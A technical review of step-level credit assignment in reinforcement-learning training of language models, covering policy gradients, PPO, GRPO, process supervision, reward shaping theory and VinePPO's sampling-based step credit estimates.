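# Step-level credit assignment and advantage modulation in policy-gradient training of language models

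## How policy-gradient training gives every token the same credit

Step-level credit assignment is a family of techniques for training language models by reinforcement learning, in which a system improves through trial and reward. A language model that solves a mathematics problem usually writes out its reasoning before it states an answer. The common training methods check only the final answer, then make the whole text more or less likely, including both sound and unsound reasoning. Step-level methods give each part of the reasoning its own credit. One such method, advantage modulation, multiplies the credit for the whole text by a factor that differs from step to step. Most published experiments with these techniques use models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which are small compared with commercial systems.

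### The language model as a policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to language models. The state is the prompt together with the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The next state is the old text with the new token appended, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens. The policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. A trajectory is one complete sampled answer, including the reasoning.

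The model usually receives a single reward at the end of its response. For math problems, a program compares the final answer with the known one, and for code, it runs tests. This is an outcome reward, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A process reward scores an individual step of the reasoning.

An outcome reward takes little computation, but it is a single number for a text that may be very long. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) puts typical answers at about 500 tokens for grade-school problems and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. Agents, which call tools and read the results over many turns, routinely produce 100,000 tokens or more. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each part of such a trajectory contributed to its outcome.

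### The policy gradient, the baseline and the advantage

Policy-gradient training raises or lowers the probability of sampled text in proportion to how well it turned out. The update has the form

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the probability of token $a_t$ after the text $s_t$. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that token more likely. $\Psi_t$ is the weight on the move, and credit assignment comes down to what number to put there. The simplest method, REINFORCE, uses the total reward for every token.

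That is correct on average but very noisy. The standard remedy is to subtract from the reward a baseline, a number that does not depend on the token chosen. The baseline's contribution averages to zero over all the tokens the model might have picked, so subtracting it leaves the expected update unchanged and can reduce its variance substantially. A natural baseline is the model's expected reward. If a model solves a question nine times in ten, the baseline is 0.9, so a correct answer carries a weight of +0.1 and a wrong one a weight of −0.9.

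The advantage makes this idea exact:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the expected reward from following the policy from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward from taking action $a$ first and then following the policy. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) explain in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that using the advantage as the weight gives almost the lowest possible variance, and that the advantage is positive when the action is better than the policy's default behaviour and negative when it is worse.

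The definition concerns one action in one state, so in theory every token has its own advantage. But $Q$ and $V$ are unknown in practice, and the popular way of estimating them discards the differences between tokens.

### PPO and its learned value function

An older way of estimating them keeps the detail, at a price. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, normally trains a value function alongside the policy. This is a network that predicts $V$ for any partial trajectory. The change from one prediction to the next gives a local signal,

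$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at that moment and $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards, commonly set to 1 for language models. Say the predicted chance of success is 0.7 just before an arithmetic slip and 0.1 just after it. Then $\delta$ is −0.6 at the slip and close to zero where the prediction holds steady.

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up these local signals, with less weight on those further ahead:

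$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{t+l}$$

At $\lambda = 0$, only the immediate change counts, so noise is low, but any error in the value function directly affects the training signal. At $\lambda = 1$, with $\gamma$ also at 1, the sum equals the total remaining reward minus $V(s_t)$. This is correct on average even if the value function is poor, but it includes the noise of everything that happens later. Intermediate values of $\lambda$ trade off noise against error from the value function.

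PPO also clips its updates. It reuses each batch of samples for several updates, which without a limit often leads to destructively large changes in the policy. PPO therefore tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ between a token's probability under the new policy and its probability under the policy that sampled it. Once that ratio has moved beyond $1-\varepsilon$ or $1+\varepsilon$ in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further does not increase the objective. With the usual $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage has no incentive to become more likely once its probability has risen by 20%. Schulman, Wolski and their co-authors tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, using tiny networks rather than language models. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, they measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit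 on the updates. Clipping limits the size of an update but does not affect how PPO divides credit within a trajectory.

The value function takes a lot of compute because it is typically another network about the same size as the policy. It has to learn a prediction for every token from a reward that arrives only after the last one. Zhang calls it notoriously difficult to train accurately at this scale. Yang and colleagues find that methods without a value function now dominate practice.

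### GRPO

The best known of these is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the intuition: the update compares several answers to a single question. For each question the current model samples a group of $G$ answers $o_1, \dots, o_G$, and a checker gives them rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$. The advantage of answer $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

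$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

The group mean does the work of the baseline, so no value function is necessary. GRPO then gives this one number to every token of the answer. Token $t$ of answer $i$ contributes the term

$$\ell_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

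and training maximises the average of these terms, taken first over the $L_i$ tokens of each answer and then over the group:

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t}\ell_{i,t}\right]$$

The clipping comes from PPO. The factor $1/L_i$ divides by the answer's length in tokens. The $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ term penalises drift from a reference model, usually the one training started from, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. Many later recipes leave out the $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ term.

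*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that both divisions have side effects. Dividing by length makes the penalty per token smaller for longer wrong answers, so training favours long wrong answers over short wrong ones. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves. The paper's variant, Dr. GRPO, drops both divisions. The formula that Zhang gives for GRPO lacks the standard deviation, so it is actually the Dr. GRPO advantage.

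### A worked example

Four friends buy one ticket each at £12 and share a single £8 discount equally. How much does each pay? The correct answer is £10. Suppose the model samples these four answers.

| Answer | Reasoning | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Four friends make two pairs, so each saves 2. 12 − 2 = 10. | 1 | +1.73 |
| B | 4 × 12 = 48. 48 − 8 = 40. 40 ÷ 4 = 8. | 0 | −0.58 |
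| C | 12 − 8 = 4. | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | A ticket costs 12, so each pays 12. | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer therefore gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each of the others gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about −0.58.

Answer A is a lucky guess. Counting pairs of friends has nothing to do with the discount and gives 2 only by coincidence, yet training reinforces that sentence as strongly as the valid subtraction after it. In Answer B, the first two steps are what a good solution needs, and only the last division is wrong. Training penalizes all three steps equally, and as strongly as the hopeless reasoning in C.

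For some errors, giving every token the same credit does less harm than the table suggests. A step like "4 × 12 = 48" will turn up in many samples over a training run, and if it helps, it will appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones and gain on balance. In any single trajectory, though, the effect of an action is mixed up with the effects of everything before and after it, and a handful of answers per question leaves a lot of that noise in. GRPO also gives some implicit step-level credit, because the advantages of answers that share an opening partly cancel on the shared part. However, more sampling doesn't correct an invalid shortcut that usually lands on the right number, because an outcome reward will reinforce that shortcut for as long as it works.

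Uniform credit gets noisier as trajectories get longer. Zhang considers it a crude approximation that works for shorter trajectories but becomes steadily less informative for agents, where a wrong tool call on the third turn receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove an identity that makes the coarseness of the signal plain. When $k$ of $G$ answers are correct, and setting aside clipping, length division and the drift penalty, the GRPO update for a question is

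$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average gradients of the log-probabilities of whole correct answers and whole wrong ones. In the ticket example $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{3}/4$, the same 0.43 as before. Nothing in the expression refers to a position inside an answer. All the update contains is a contrast between complete texts, scaled by how much the group's rewards disagree.

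The model learns nothing from a group whose answers all get the same reward. If all four answers had been wrong, each reward would equal the mean and every numerator would be zero. The standard deviation would also be zero, so strictly speaking the normalised advantage is undefined, as *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) notes, but in practice the update is zero. The same happens when all four answers are correct. DAPO, a GRPO variant, discards such groups, which are common when questions are very hard or very easy, and samples others. Either way, if answer B were in an all-wrong group, its two good steps would earn no credit, and the training algorithm would treat them the same as the nonsense in C.

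### Early work on process supervision

Concern about right answers with wrong reasoning is older than GRPO. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on grade-school word problems with a 70-billion-parameter model. The model got 23.5% of problems wrong when trained on final answers alone and 22.3% wrong when trained to imitate human-written solutions. But human raters found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the correct answers from the outcome-trained model, against 11.4% for the imitator. These rates are rough, since the first would be 7.9% if both raters had to agree on the error and 31.7% if one sufficed. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) published 800,000 human labels for single steps in solutions to harder competition problems, marking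 each solution only as far as its first error. The team trained a process reward model (PRM), which scores reasoning steps, and used it to pick the best of many sampled solutions. On 234 recent science and mathematics exam questions, it picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes. Neither project used step scores in a policy gradient. Uesato and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned on selected samples, which is called expert iteration, and Lightman and colleagues did not train the solution-writing model by reinforcement learning. Their results show that step labels carry information about reasoning, but not what happens when a model is trained against them.

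### Cutting text into steps

A step is a block of consecutive tokens treated as one unit of reasoning. Assigning credit to a step requires deciding where it begins and ends. *TRACES* (2026) reviews the ways to do this and observes that there is no agreed method.

Responses are usually split into steps by a simple rule. The most common, described in *PDCR* (2026), starts a new step at each line break or after a full stop followed by a space. In early work, Lightman and colleagues made this easy by first training their model to put each step on its own line. Modern reasoning models write more loosely, but they tend to leave a blank line between thoughts. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) tested how well those blank lines track the content. In a large annotated corpus, 82.2% of the paragraphs contained exactly one kind of mental process, such as deriving a result or organising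 information, and about 16% contained two. In a sample of 100 answers, splitting at sentences instead raised the share of single-process units from 73.2% to 89.0%, but it also raised the number of units a step judge has to score from about 112 to 182 per answer.

Some papers do not treat every blank line as a step boundary. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) argues that doing so breaks up connected reasoning and produces too many steps in long answers, so it removes all line breaks and has a language model divide the text again. *ATTNPO* (2026) starts a new step at signal phrases such as "First" or "Therefore" only when they follow a blank line, but at "Wait" wherever it appears, because that word often opens a redundant check. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses fixed segments of roughly equal token count, regardless of wording.

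Other methods split the response where the model was uncertain about the next token. *PRPO* (2026) places boundaries at peaks of entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. *RREDCoT* (2026) argues that entropy can also be high when the model is choosing between synonyms that lead to the same continuation, so a peak may not mark a real decision. It instead splits at line breaks, then merges neighbouring segments with the lowest entropy.

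For agents, the natural unit of credit is the turn, which is everything the model writes before the environment responds. Turn boundaries are unambiguous, but a turn can contain both long reasoning and a tool call, and turn-level credit is the same for both.

Where an answer is divided into steps matters because a step is the smallest unit that can receive its own credit. Splitting answer B at its full stops leaves the error alone in the third step. If the whole paragraph is one step, the two correct calculations get the same credit as the wrong one, which repeats the original problem on a smaller scale. Segments can also be too short to judge, since half an equation is neither right nor wrong.

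Few papers directly compare rules for cutting responses into segments within one training method. *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (2025) compares two on a 14-billion-parameter model. Cutting at keywords gave a final accuracy of 64.72% and an average response length of 3,477, while cutting at points of low confidence gave 64.91% and 3,415. The 0.19-point accuracy gap is too small to favour either rule, although response length changed differently during training. It fell steadily with keywords, but rose, fell and rose again with confidence. That method used segments to discourage overlong reasoning. A method that uses them to locate errors depends much more on whether the boundary falls between the good step and the bad one.

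## What credit a step deserves, and what step labels can add in principle

The natural credit for a step is the change it makes in the model's chance of success. Let $s_k$ be the question together with the first $k$ steps of an answer, and let $V(s_k)$ be the probability that the current policy, continuing from there, reaches a correct final answer. Step $k$ then deserves

$$c_k = V(s_k) - V(s_{k-1})$$

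This is the advantage again, with a whole step as the action. Appending a step to a text leaves nothing to chance, so the value $Q$ of taking the step is simply the value of the text that results. After the last step $K$, the outcome $R$ takes the place of the probability, and the credits have a fixed total:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k = R - V(s_0)$$

Every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes.

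Suppose a model has a 0.5 chance of solving a problem. Its first step raises the chance to 0.7, its second lowers it to 0.2, and its third gives a wrong answer, which lowers the chance to 0. The credits are +0.2, −0.5 and −0.2. They sum to −0.5, which is the outcome of 0 minus the starting probability of 0.5. An outcome method with a baseline of 0.5 would give −0.5 to each of the three steps, including the first, whose credit should be +0.2.

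Before the model writes a step, the expected credit is zero, because $V(s_{k-1})$ is the average of $V(s_k)$ over all the steps that might come next. A step that the model was almost certain to write therefore gets almost no credit, even if every solution needs it. Zhang describes an older method, RUDDER, that applied the same idea by training a network to predict the final return from a partial trajectory and crediting each step with the change in the prediction.

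When the model acts as an agent, the environment replies after each turn, so the change in $V$ from one turn to the next depends partly on chance in the reply. The advantage averages over the possible replies, which leaves only the credit for the agent's choice.

### Credit and logical correctness

A step's validity depends on the problem and the text, but its credit also depends on the policy that will finish the answer. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) distinguishes the two by defining $V$ as the probability of success and separately labeling each step 1 if it is valid and 0 if it is not.

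The ticket problem from the previous section shows how far a step's credit can diverge from its validity. Suppose the model starts with a 0.25 chance of success. Once it has written the invalid step that four friends make two pairs and so each saves 2, it nearly always subtracts 2 from 12 and answers 10. Its chance of success rises to perhaps 0.95, so the invalid step earns +0.70. If the model instead writes the valid steps 4 × 12 = 48 and 48 − 8 = 40 but usually gets the next division wrong, its chance from there may be only 0.10, and the two steps together earn −0.15. A stronger model would finish the division, and the same two steps would earn positive credit.

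So $c_k$ is ideal only for raising the rate of correct final answers. Even a perfect estimate of it would still reinforce the lucky guess. Training for sound reasoning as well requires information about validity from a source other than the success rate.

### Potential-based shaping

Training often adds step scores to the outcome reward, which can change which policy is best. Suppose a model receives 0.1 whenever a step brings it closer to a solution and no penalty when a step undoes that progress. It can then collect reward indefinitely by writing a step, retracting it and writing it again.

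Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping, the practice of adding such rewards, to schemes that lack a particular form. The safe form starts from any function $\Phi$ of the state, called the potential, and adds the reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for a move from $s$ to $s'$. With $\gamma = 1$ and a potential of zero at the end, the extra rewards over a whole answer telescope to $-\Phi(s_0)$. All answers to a question start from the same $s_0$, so all their totals shift by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Writing and retracting a step now earns nothing.

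*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse. Any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, may make a worse policy optimal unless one assumes more about the problem. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies.

Step credit has the form of potential-based reward shaping. If we use $V$ as the potential and add the shaping reward to the outcome reward $R$, each step before the last receives $V(s_k) - V(s_{k-1})$, and the last receives $R - V(s_{K-1})$.

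The guarantee concerns which policy is best under the total reward, not how fast training reaches it. If a policy gradient weights each step by all the reward that follows it, the shaping terms after state $s$ sum to $-\Phi(s)$. This sum acts as a baseline, which can reduce noise but cannot change the expected update. If each step instead receives only its own difference in potential, the update is correct when $\Phi$ is the current policy's true $V$, and any error in $\Phi$ directly affects the training signal. Wiewiora similarly shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for learners that store estimates of $Q$, potential-based shaping produces the same updates as starting from different initial estimates.

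### Advantages are safe as rewards, and Q-values may not be

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask what happens when step scores replace the original reward altogether. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$, and let $A^\mu$ be the advantage function of some fixed reference policy $\mu$. If $A^\mu$ serves as the reward for each step, the expected total becomes

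$$J_{A^\mu}(\pi) = J(\pi) - J(\mu)$$

The last term is a constant, so the same policy is best under both rewards. This holds for any $\mu$, including a bad one. With estimated advantages, the possible loss grows with the estimation error and the number of steps.

The same does not hold for $Q$. Jia and colleagues construct a problem with two choices in a row. Opening 0 leads to a state where one finish pays 1 and the other pays 0. Opening 1 leads to a state where the finishes pay 2/3 and 1/2. The reference policy picks opening 0 and would take the worse finish in either state. Adding up the step scores along each path gives these totals:

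| Path | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening 0, better finish | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opening 0, worse finish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opening 1, better finish | 2/3 | 7/6 | 2/3 |
| Opening 1, worse finish | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

Summed Q-values favour opening 1, which loses the learner a third of the available reward. This happens because the Q-value of opening 1 already includes the 1/2 that the reference policy would go on to collect, and the Q-value of the finish counts the reward again. Subtracting $V$ at each step removes this double counting. The problem matters in practice because a common step score, the share of sampled continuations that succeed, is an estimate of $Q$.

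### When outcome labels are enough

Even if outcomes determine the ideal credit, a learner might need fewer trajectories with step labels than with outcome labels. Jia and colleagues settle this dispute for offline learning, where the learner works from a fixed set of past trajectories.

Their method fits a reward function for single steps by least squares, requiring only that the predicted rewards of a trajectory add up to its recorded total. It then hands these imputed step rewards to any algorithm that expects step rewards. With $n$ trajectories of $H$ steps, and leaving out a logarithmic factor, the error in a policy's predicted performance is at most of order

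$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{C/n}$$

The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes an action in a given state and how often the policy that collected the data took it. Learning from step labels depends on the same coefficient, so outcome labels are no harder to learn from, up to a factor polynomial in $H$.

This is surprising because the fit constrains only totals. Errors of +1 on one step and −1 on another cancel in the data, but a new policy might combine steps so that they no longer cancel. One would therefore expect to need data that cover whole trajectories, and the corresponding ratio for trajectories can be exponentially larger than $C$.

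The proof avoids this problem by using states that many trajectories share. Suppose several routes lead into a state and several lead out. If every combination of a route in and a route out has a total error near zero, then all the routes in must have nearly the same error, which the error on each route out nearly cancels. The total therefore remains accurate for a new policy that recombines these routes.

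Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study learning when only the sum of $H$ step rewards is observed, with each reward between 0 and 1. They prove that, under constant coverage, getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy for that sum takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, with upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors. This is a factor of $H$ more than with step rewards. Their hard case has only two actions and deterministic transitions, so the extra factor comes purely from summing the $H$ rewards into one number.

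The coverage assumption is hard to satisfy for language models. Their state is the entire text so far, so only one route leads to any state, and the argument about recombining routes does not help. Jia and colleagues concede in their discussion of preference training that, at the token level, covering states and actions essentially means covering whole trajectories. Suppose there are two possible choices at each of 20 steps, the data come from a policy that chooses at random, and the target policy always follows one path. The target policy makes the final choice on that path every time, while the data policy does so about once in a million tries, so $C = 2^{20}$. If the paths instead merged into two equally common states at each step, $C$ would be at most 4.

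Jia and colleagues suggest that any measured gap between outcome and process supervision is probably due to weak algorithms rather than a statistical barrier. Their theorem supports that view where states recur, but for a model that writes free text, the bound is usually too loose to be informative.

### Where an exponential gap comes from

The method VPPO, which rewards the part of a failed answer before its first error, comes with a theorem about exactly this kind of branching tree. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, consider $H$ steps with two choices at each, a single correct path, and a policy that starts by choosing at random. The policy samples one answer at a time and updates by a fixed rule. For a constant learning rate and ignoring logarithms, the expected number of samples needed to learn a near-optimal policy is

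$$\text{at least } \frac{2^H}{H} \text{ with outcome rewards, and at most } H \text{ with prefix rewards}$$

up to constants. With outcome rewards, nothing changes until the policy hits the whole correct path by chance, which takes about a million tries on average when $H$ is 20. With prefix rewards, half of the first samples already contain the correct first step. Training reinforces it, most later samples then begin correctly, and the second step becomes the one to learn. The policy works its way down the tree one level at a time.

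This does not contradict Jia and colleagues, since $C$ in this tree is $2^H$ and their bound is exponential too. Step labels would not solve this problem for an offline learner either. Data from a random policy contain the correct first 19 steps only about once in 524,000 trajectories, so there would be almost no labels for the twentieth step after 19 correct steps. Prefix rewards help because they change what the policy samples next. The exponential gain therefore requires both step labels and fresh samples.

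The theorem also requires a starting model that almost never answers correctly. A pretrained model that picks the right step 90% of the time completes 20 steps correctly in about 12% of its answers, which is often enough to learn well from outcome rewards. The tree is therefore a reasonable simplification only for questions that a model almost never solves. Finally, the theorem assumes a judge that locates the end of the correct prefix without error.

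Learners that collect their own samples do not always need step labels. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) prove that outcome labels suffice, with a number of trajectories polynomial in $H$, if some single data distribution would cover every policy under consideration and the learner's function classes are rich enough. The branching tree fails the coverage condition because its $2^H$ endings have nothing in common. But learning from outcome labels can be hard even when answers are short. Chen and colleagues also give a problem with only two steps and known transitions in which outcome labels require a number of samples exponential in $d$, the dimension of the reward function, while about $d^2$ samples suffice with step rewards for a fixed accuracy.

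How much an outcome reveals about individual steps also depends on how the step results combine. Ren and Xie show that if a trajectory of $H$ steps succeeds only when every step succeeds, an offline learner may need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories, even with good coverage and deterministic transitions. If the outcome is the sum of the step results, 19 good steps out of 20 score 19 and partial progress is visible, but if it is their product, the score is 0 whether one step failed or all of them did. Emadi illustrates the difference with a 100-step process in which each step is right 99% of the time. On average 99 steps are right, but the chance that all 100 are right is about 37%.

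A reasoning problem can be written in either form. Treating the final check as a reward on the last step makes the total reward a sum, but the states are whole texts and coverage is exponentially poor. Grouping texts by meaning so that paths merge may improve coverage, but success then depends on every step in a chain holding. Neither form automatically meets the conditions for the favourable theorems.

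Some estimates of what step labels save are much smaller. In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) derives a gap of order $n/\log n$ for a chain of $n$ non-redundant steps. For 20 steps, that is a factor of about 6.7, ignoring constants.

### How the signal from early steps fades

Emadi starts from the outcome and asks how much it reveals about a much earlier step. Emadi groups texts by meaning into abstract states and assumes that each later step blurs the difference between a good earlier state and a bad one. A contraction coefficient $\eta$ below 1 measures how much of the difference remains after one step. In a simple chain with two states, right and wrong, where each step flips the state with probability $p$, $\eta$ is $(1-2p)^2$, so a 5% chance of flipping gives $\eta = 0.81$.

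If $\Delta^2$ measures how distinguishable the good and bad versions of step $t$ are at the moment it happens, at most $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$ remains at the end. The number of outcomes needed to tell the two apart grows as the inverse of that quantity. Turned around, $n$ outcomes can reveal the quality of steps no further from the end than roughly

$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

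Emadi calls this the critical horizon. With $\eta = 0.9$, $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ and a million outcomes, it is about 110 steps. At $\eta = 0.7$ it shrinks to 32. More data help little, since doubling the number of outcomes at $\eta = 0.9$ adds fewer than seven steps. Sampling more answers from the same starting point also has a limit. If their outcomes have a correlation of $\rho$, any number of them is worth at most $1/\rho$ independent ones. A step label partway through restarts the decay, so labels only need to be close enough together that no step is too far from the next label.

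The bound has limited implications for training because it applies to tests that use only the outcomes. A learner that also recognises recurring intermediate states can learn which late states lead to success, then which earlier states lead to those, as a value function does. It may then need far fewer samples, but this again depends on whether states recur.

The other limit is that, under Emadi's assumptions, an early step is hard to evaluate because it barely affects the outcome. In the example with a critical horizon of 110, a step at that distance changes the chance of success by about a tenth of a percentage point. Its ideal credit is close to zero, so the current policy loses very little if training misses it. The step may still be invalid, and it may matter much more once later steps become reliable. A label at that distance mostly adds information about whether the step is valid.

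### When the log does not determine the credit

All of these results assume that the learner observes the state. Zhang examines the case where it does not, using a causal definition of credit. The credit of an action $a$, relative to a reference action $a'$, is the average difference in final reward between two runs that start from the same state, one with $a$ and one with $a'$. If the reference is a fresh draw from the current policy, this is the advantage. Changing the reference, or the policy that continues the run, gives a different quantity.

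Zhang proves that if one can return to the exact state before an action, run both branches and continue them under the same rules, the average difference between them is an unbiased estimate of the action's credit. For reasoning in plain text, the state is roughly the text itself. For an agent, it also includes files, web pages and databases, which the record of a run may leave out.

In that case, it may be impossible to tell from the log even whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang's proof uses a hidden coin flip. For example, an agent books tickets through site 0 or site 1 and chooses using a status light that isn't recorded in the log. It picks each site half the time, and every booking succeeds.

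In one world, site 1 always works and site 0 is down half the time, but the agent uses site 0 only when it is up. Choosing site 1 then raises the chance of success by 1/2 on average. In another world the sites swap roles, and choosing site 1 lowers the chance by 1/2. Both worlds produce the same log: identical text before the choice, the same mix of choices and a reward of 1 every time. No method that uses only the text, actions and rewards can tell the two worlds apart, however many runs it has, but rerunning the choice from a restored state would distinguish them.

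## Estimating step credit by comparing continuations

If a model finishes an answer many times from the same point, the fraction of correct results estimates its chance of success from there. The change in this fraction from before a step to after it estimates the step's credit. These methods don't need a judge of the reasoning, because they use only the check on final answers that outcome training already has.

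### VinePPO

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, keep PPO's update but replace its value network with sampling. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The current model writes an answer, and a simple rule cuts it into steps. For competition problems, the rule cuts at line breaks and at punctuation outside formulas, then tries to split any piece longer than 100 characters.
2. For each prefix $s_k$, which is the question plus the first $k$ steps, the model receives that text as a new prompt and writes $M$ continuations.
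3. A program checks their final answers. The share that are correct is the estimated value of the prefix, $\hat V(s_k) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_j R_j$.
4. Every token of step $k$ gets the advantage $\hat c_k = \hat V(s_k) - \hat V(s_{k-1})$, with the actual outcome again standing in for the value after the last step.

If five of nine continuations sampled from just before a step succeed, and two of nine sampled from just after it succeed, the step's credit is 2/9 − 5/9, or about −0.33. VinePPO then trains on the original answer and discards the continuations, which it uses only to estimate credit.

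The estimate is correct on average for any $M$, even $M = 1$, but a learned value network's estimate may not be. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested the accuracy of one such network by training a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics and computing reference values from 256 continuations per prefix. PPO's value network scored well on the standard measure of fit. But for most of training it did little better than chance at identifying the best of five possible next steps, whereas VinePPO's estimates identified it reliably. The network's errors also grew towards the end of an answer, while VinePPO's estimates became more accurate there because late continuations vary less.

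VinePPO's estimates came within 0.05 of the reference value 70–90% of the time, compared with up to 65% for the value network's predictions, but this measure makes it easier to overrate the advantage of sampling. With nine continuations, every estimate is a multiple of 1/9, and no multiple of 1/9 is within 0.05 of one half. VinePPO's high score must therefore come mostly from prefixes that are almost certain to succeed or fail.

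### Noise and cost

Each continuation either succeeds or fails, so if the true chance of success is $p$, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{M}}$$

With a success probability of $p = 0.5$ and $M = 9$ continuations per prefix, the standard error of each estimate is 0.17. A step's credit is the difference between two such estimates, and its standard error is 0.24. A step that raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6 will get a negative credit estimate about a quarter of the time. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.05 would take 200 continuations per prefix.

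An error in the estimate for one prefix shifts credit between neighbouring steps. If the estimate is 0.1 too high, the last step in that prefix gets 0.1 too much credit and the next step gets 0.1 too little. These errors cancel when the credits are summed, so the total for the answer is still right, apart from any error in the starting value.

Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps barely change the chance of success, so the noise in a single step's estimate is often larger than the step's effect. Training still works because the errors average out over many steps and questions. In a test on a 1.1-billion-parameter model, even one continuation per prefix worked well, and accuracy rose further with three and nine. The estimate has no noise where the outcome is certain, because all the continuations agree.

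Sampling continuations takes a lot of compute. An answer with 30 steps has 30 prefixes to evaluate, counting the bare question but not the finished answer, so sampling nine continuations from each adds 270 in total. Continuations from later prefixes are shorter, and if all steps have equal length, the extra text amounts to about 140 full answers. Long reasoning requires many more continuations, about 1,000 for an answer with 112 paragraphs, the average in the annotated corpus described earlier. The VinePPO experiments capped answers at 1,024 tokens.

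Within that cap, the measured slowdown was moderate. Each training iteration took up to twice as long as PPO's for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for the smaller one. Fast inference software generates continuations in bulk, and PPO has its own overhead, including 112 GB of memory for a 7-billion-parameter value network. VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy with 2.8 times fewer updates for the larger model and 9 times fewer for the smaller, which cut the total time to reach that accuracy by factors of about 1.5 and 3. Other projects spread the computation by using continuations to label training data for a process reward model.

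### Whether a text prefix restores the state

VinePPO assumes that giving a model the text of a prefix restores the state it was in when it generated that prefix, which is only approximately true. While generating text, a model stores intermediate results for every token. When it reads the same text as a new prompt, the software recomputes those results in a different order and alongside different requests, so rounding slightly changes the probabilities. If two possible tokens are almost tied, the model can pick a different one, and the texts then diverge.

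Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured the effect of re-feeding on grade-school problems, at tokens where the model's top two choices were close. The chosen token's credit was the success rate after it minus the success rate after the best alternative. Matteson estimated this credit twice by resuming from the stored state, then once by re-feeding the text, with the same random seeds each time. The main test used a 7-billion-parameter model and four continuations per choice. Among tokens with a nonzero estimate in at least one run, re-feeding changed the sign of the estimate 33.8% of the time, while repeating the stored-state run changed it 15.1% of the time. Most of these changes were to or from zero, and reversals between positive and negative made up only 3.9% and 1.1%, respectively.

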